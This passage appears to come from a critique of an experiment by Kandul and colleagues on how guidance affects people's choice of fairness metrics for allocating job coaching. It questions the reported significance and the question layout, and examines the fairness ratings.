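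The second question is much like asking whether the ability to find a job is an essential feature. 31 people supported the narrower comparison and 24 opposed it.

The numbers of choices below follow from the totals in the paper:

| Metric | Gap between groups | Chosen without guidance | Chosen with guidance | Average final rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of correct predictions | 5 points | 19 | 6 | 4.2 |
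| Share who get coaching | 21 points | 14 | 8 | 2.95 |
| Share who get coaching, among those who would find a job | 9 points | 17 | 31 | 3.44 |
| Share who get coaching and find a job | 23 points | 4 | 10 | 2.5 |

(The published rates behind these gaps cannot all be right as labelled, because those for white job seekers add up to more than 100% of the group.)

Kandul and colleagues emphasise the last metric, which they consider the best match for a utility-based view. They report that guidance made people significantly more likely to choose it, with a z-score of 3.28. But the counts, which rose from 4 of 54 to 10 of 55, give a z-score of about 1.7, below the usual significance threshold of 1.96.

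The choices changed overall, and a shift this large would arise by chance only about twice in a thousand experiments. But the layout of the questions could explain the shift. The two questions allow six combinations of answers, and three of these lead to the metric that 31 people chose. Someone answering at random would therefore end up with it half the time, compared with a quarter of the time in the control group. Kandul and colleagues found that the guided choices did not differ significantly from this random pattern. They conclude that guidance helps people make more informed decisions, but the experiment cannot separate the effect of better reflection from the effect of the layout.

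Guidance made no significant difference to the final fairness ratings, while the size of the gap mattered more. In a regression, a gap 10 percentage points larger went with a rating about 0.6 points lower. All participants rated the same decisions and differed only in the metric they had used to describe those decisions. They chose the metric themselves, so their earlier opinions may explain part of this pattern.

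The participants were outsiders judging a hypothetical case in another country, so the results may not carry over to people who need the coaching or run the agency. Even so, the experiment is a reason for caution about essential features chosen by one group in answer to one form of question. An organisation could ask the question in several ways, include people affected by the decision, and check whether respondents choose the same features each time.
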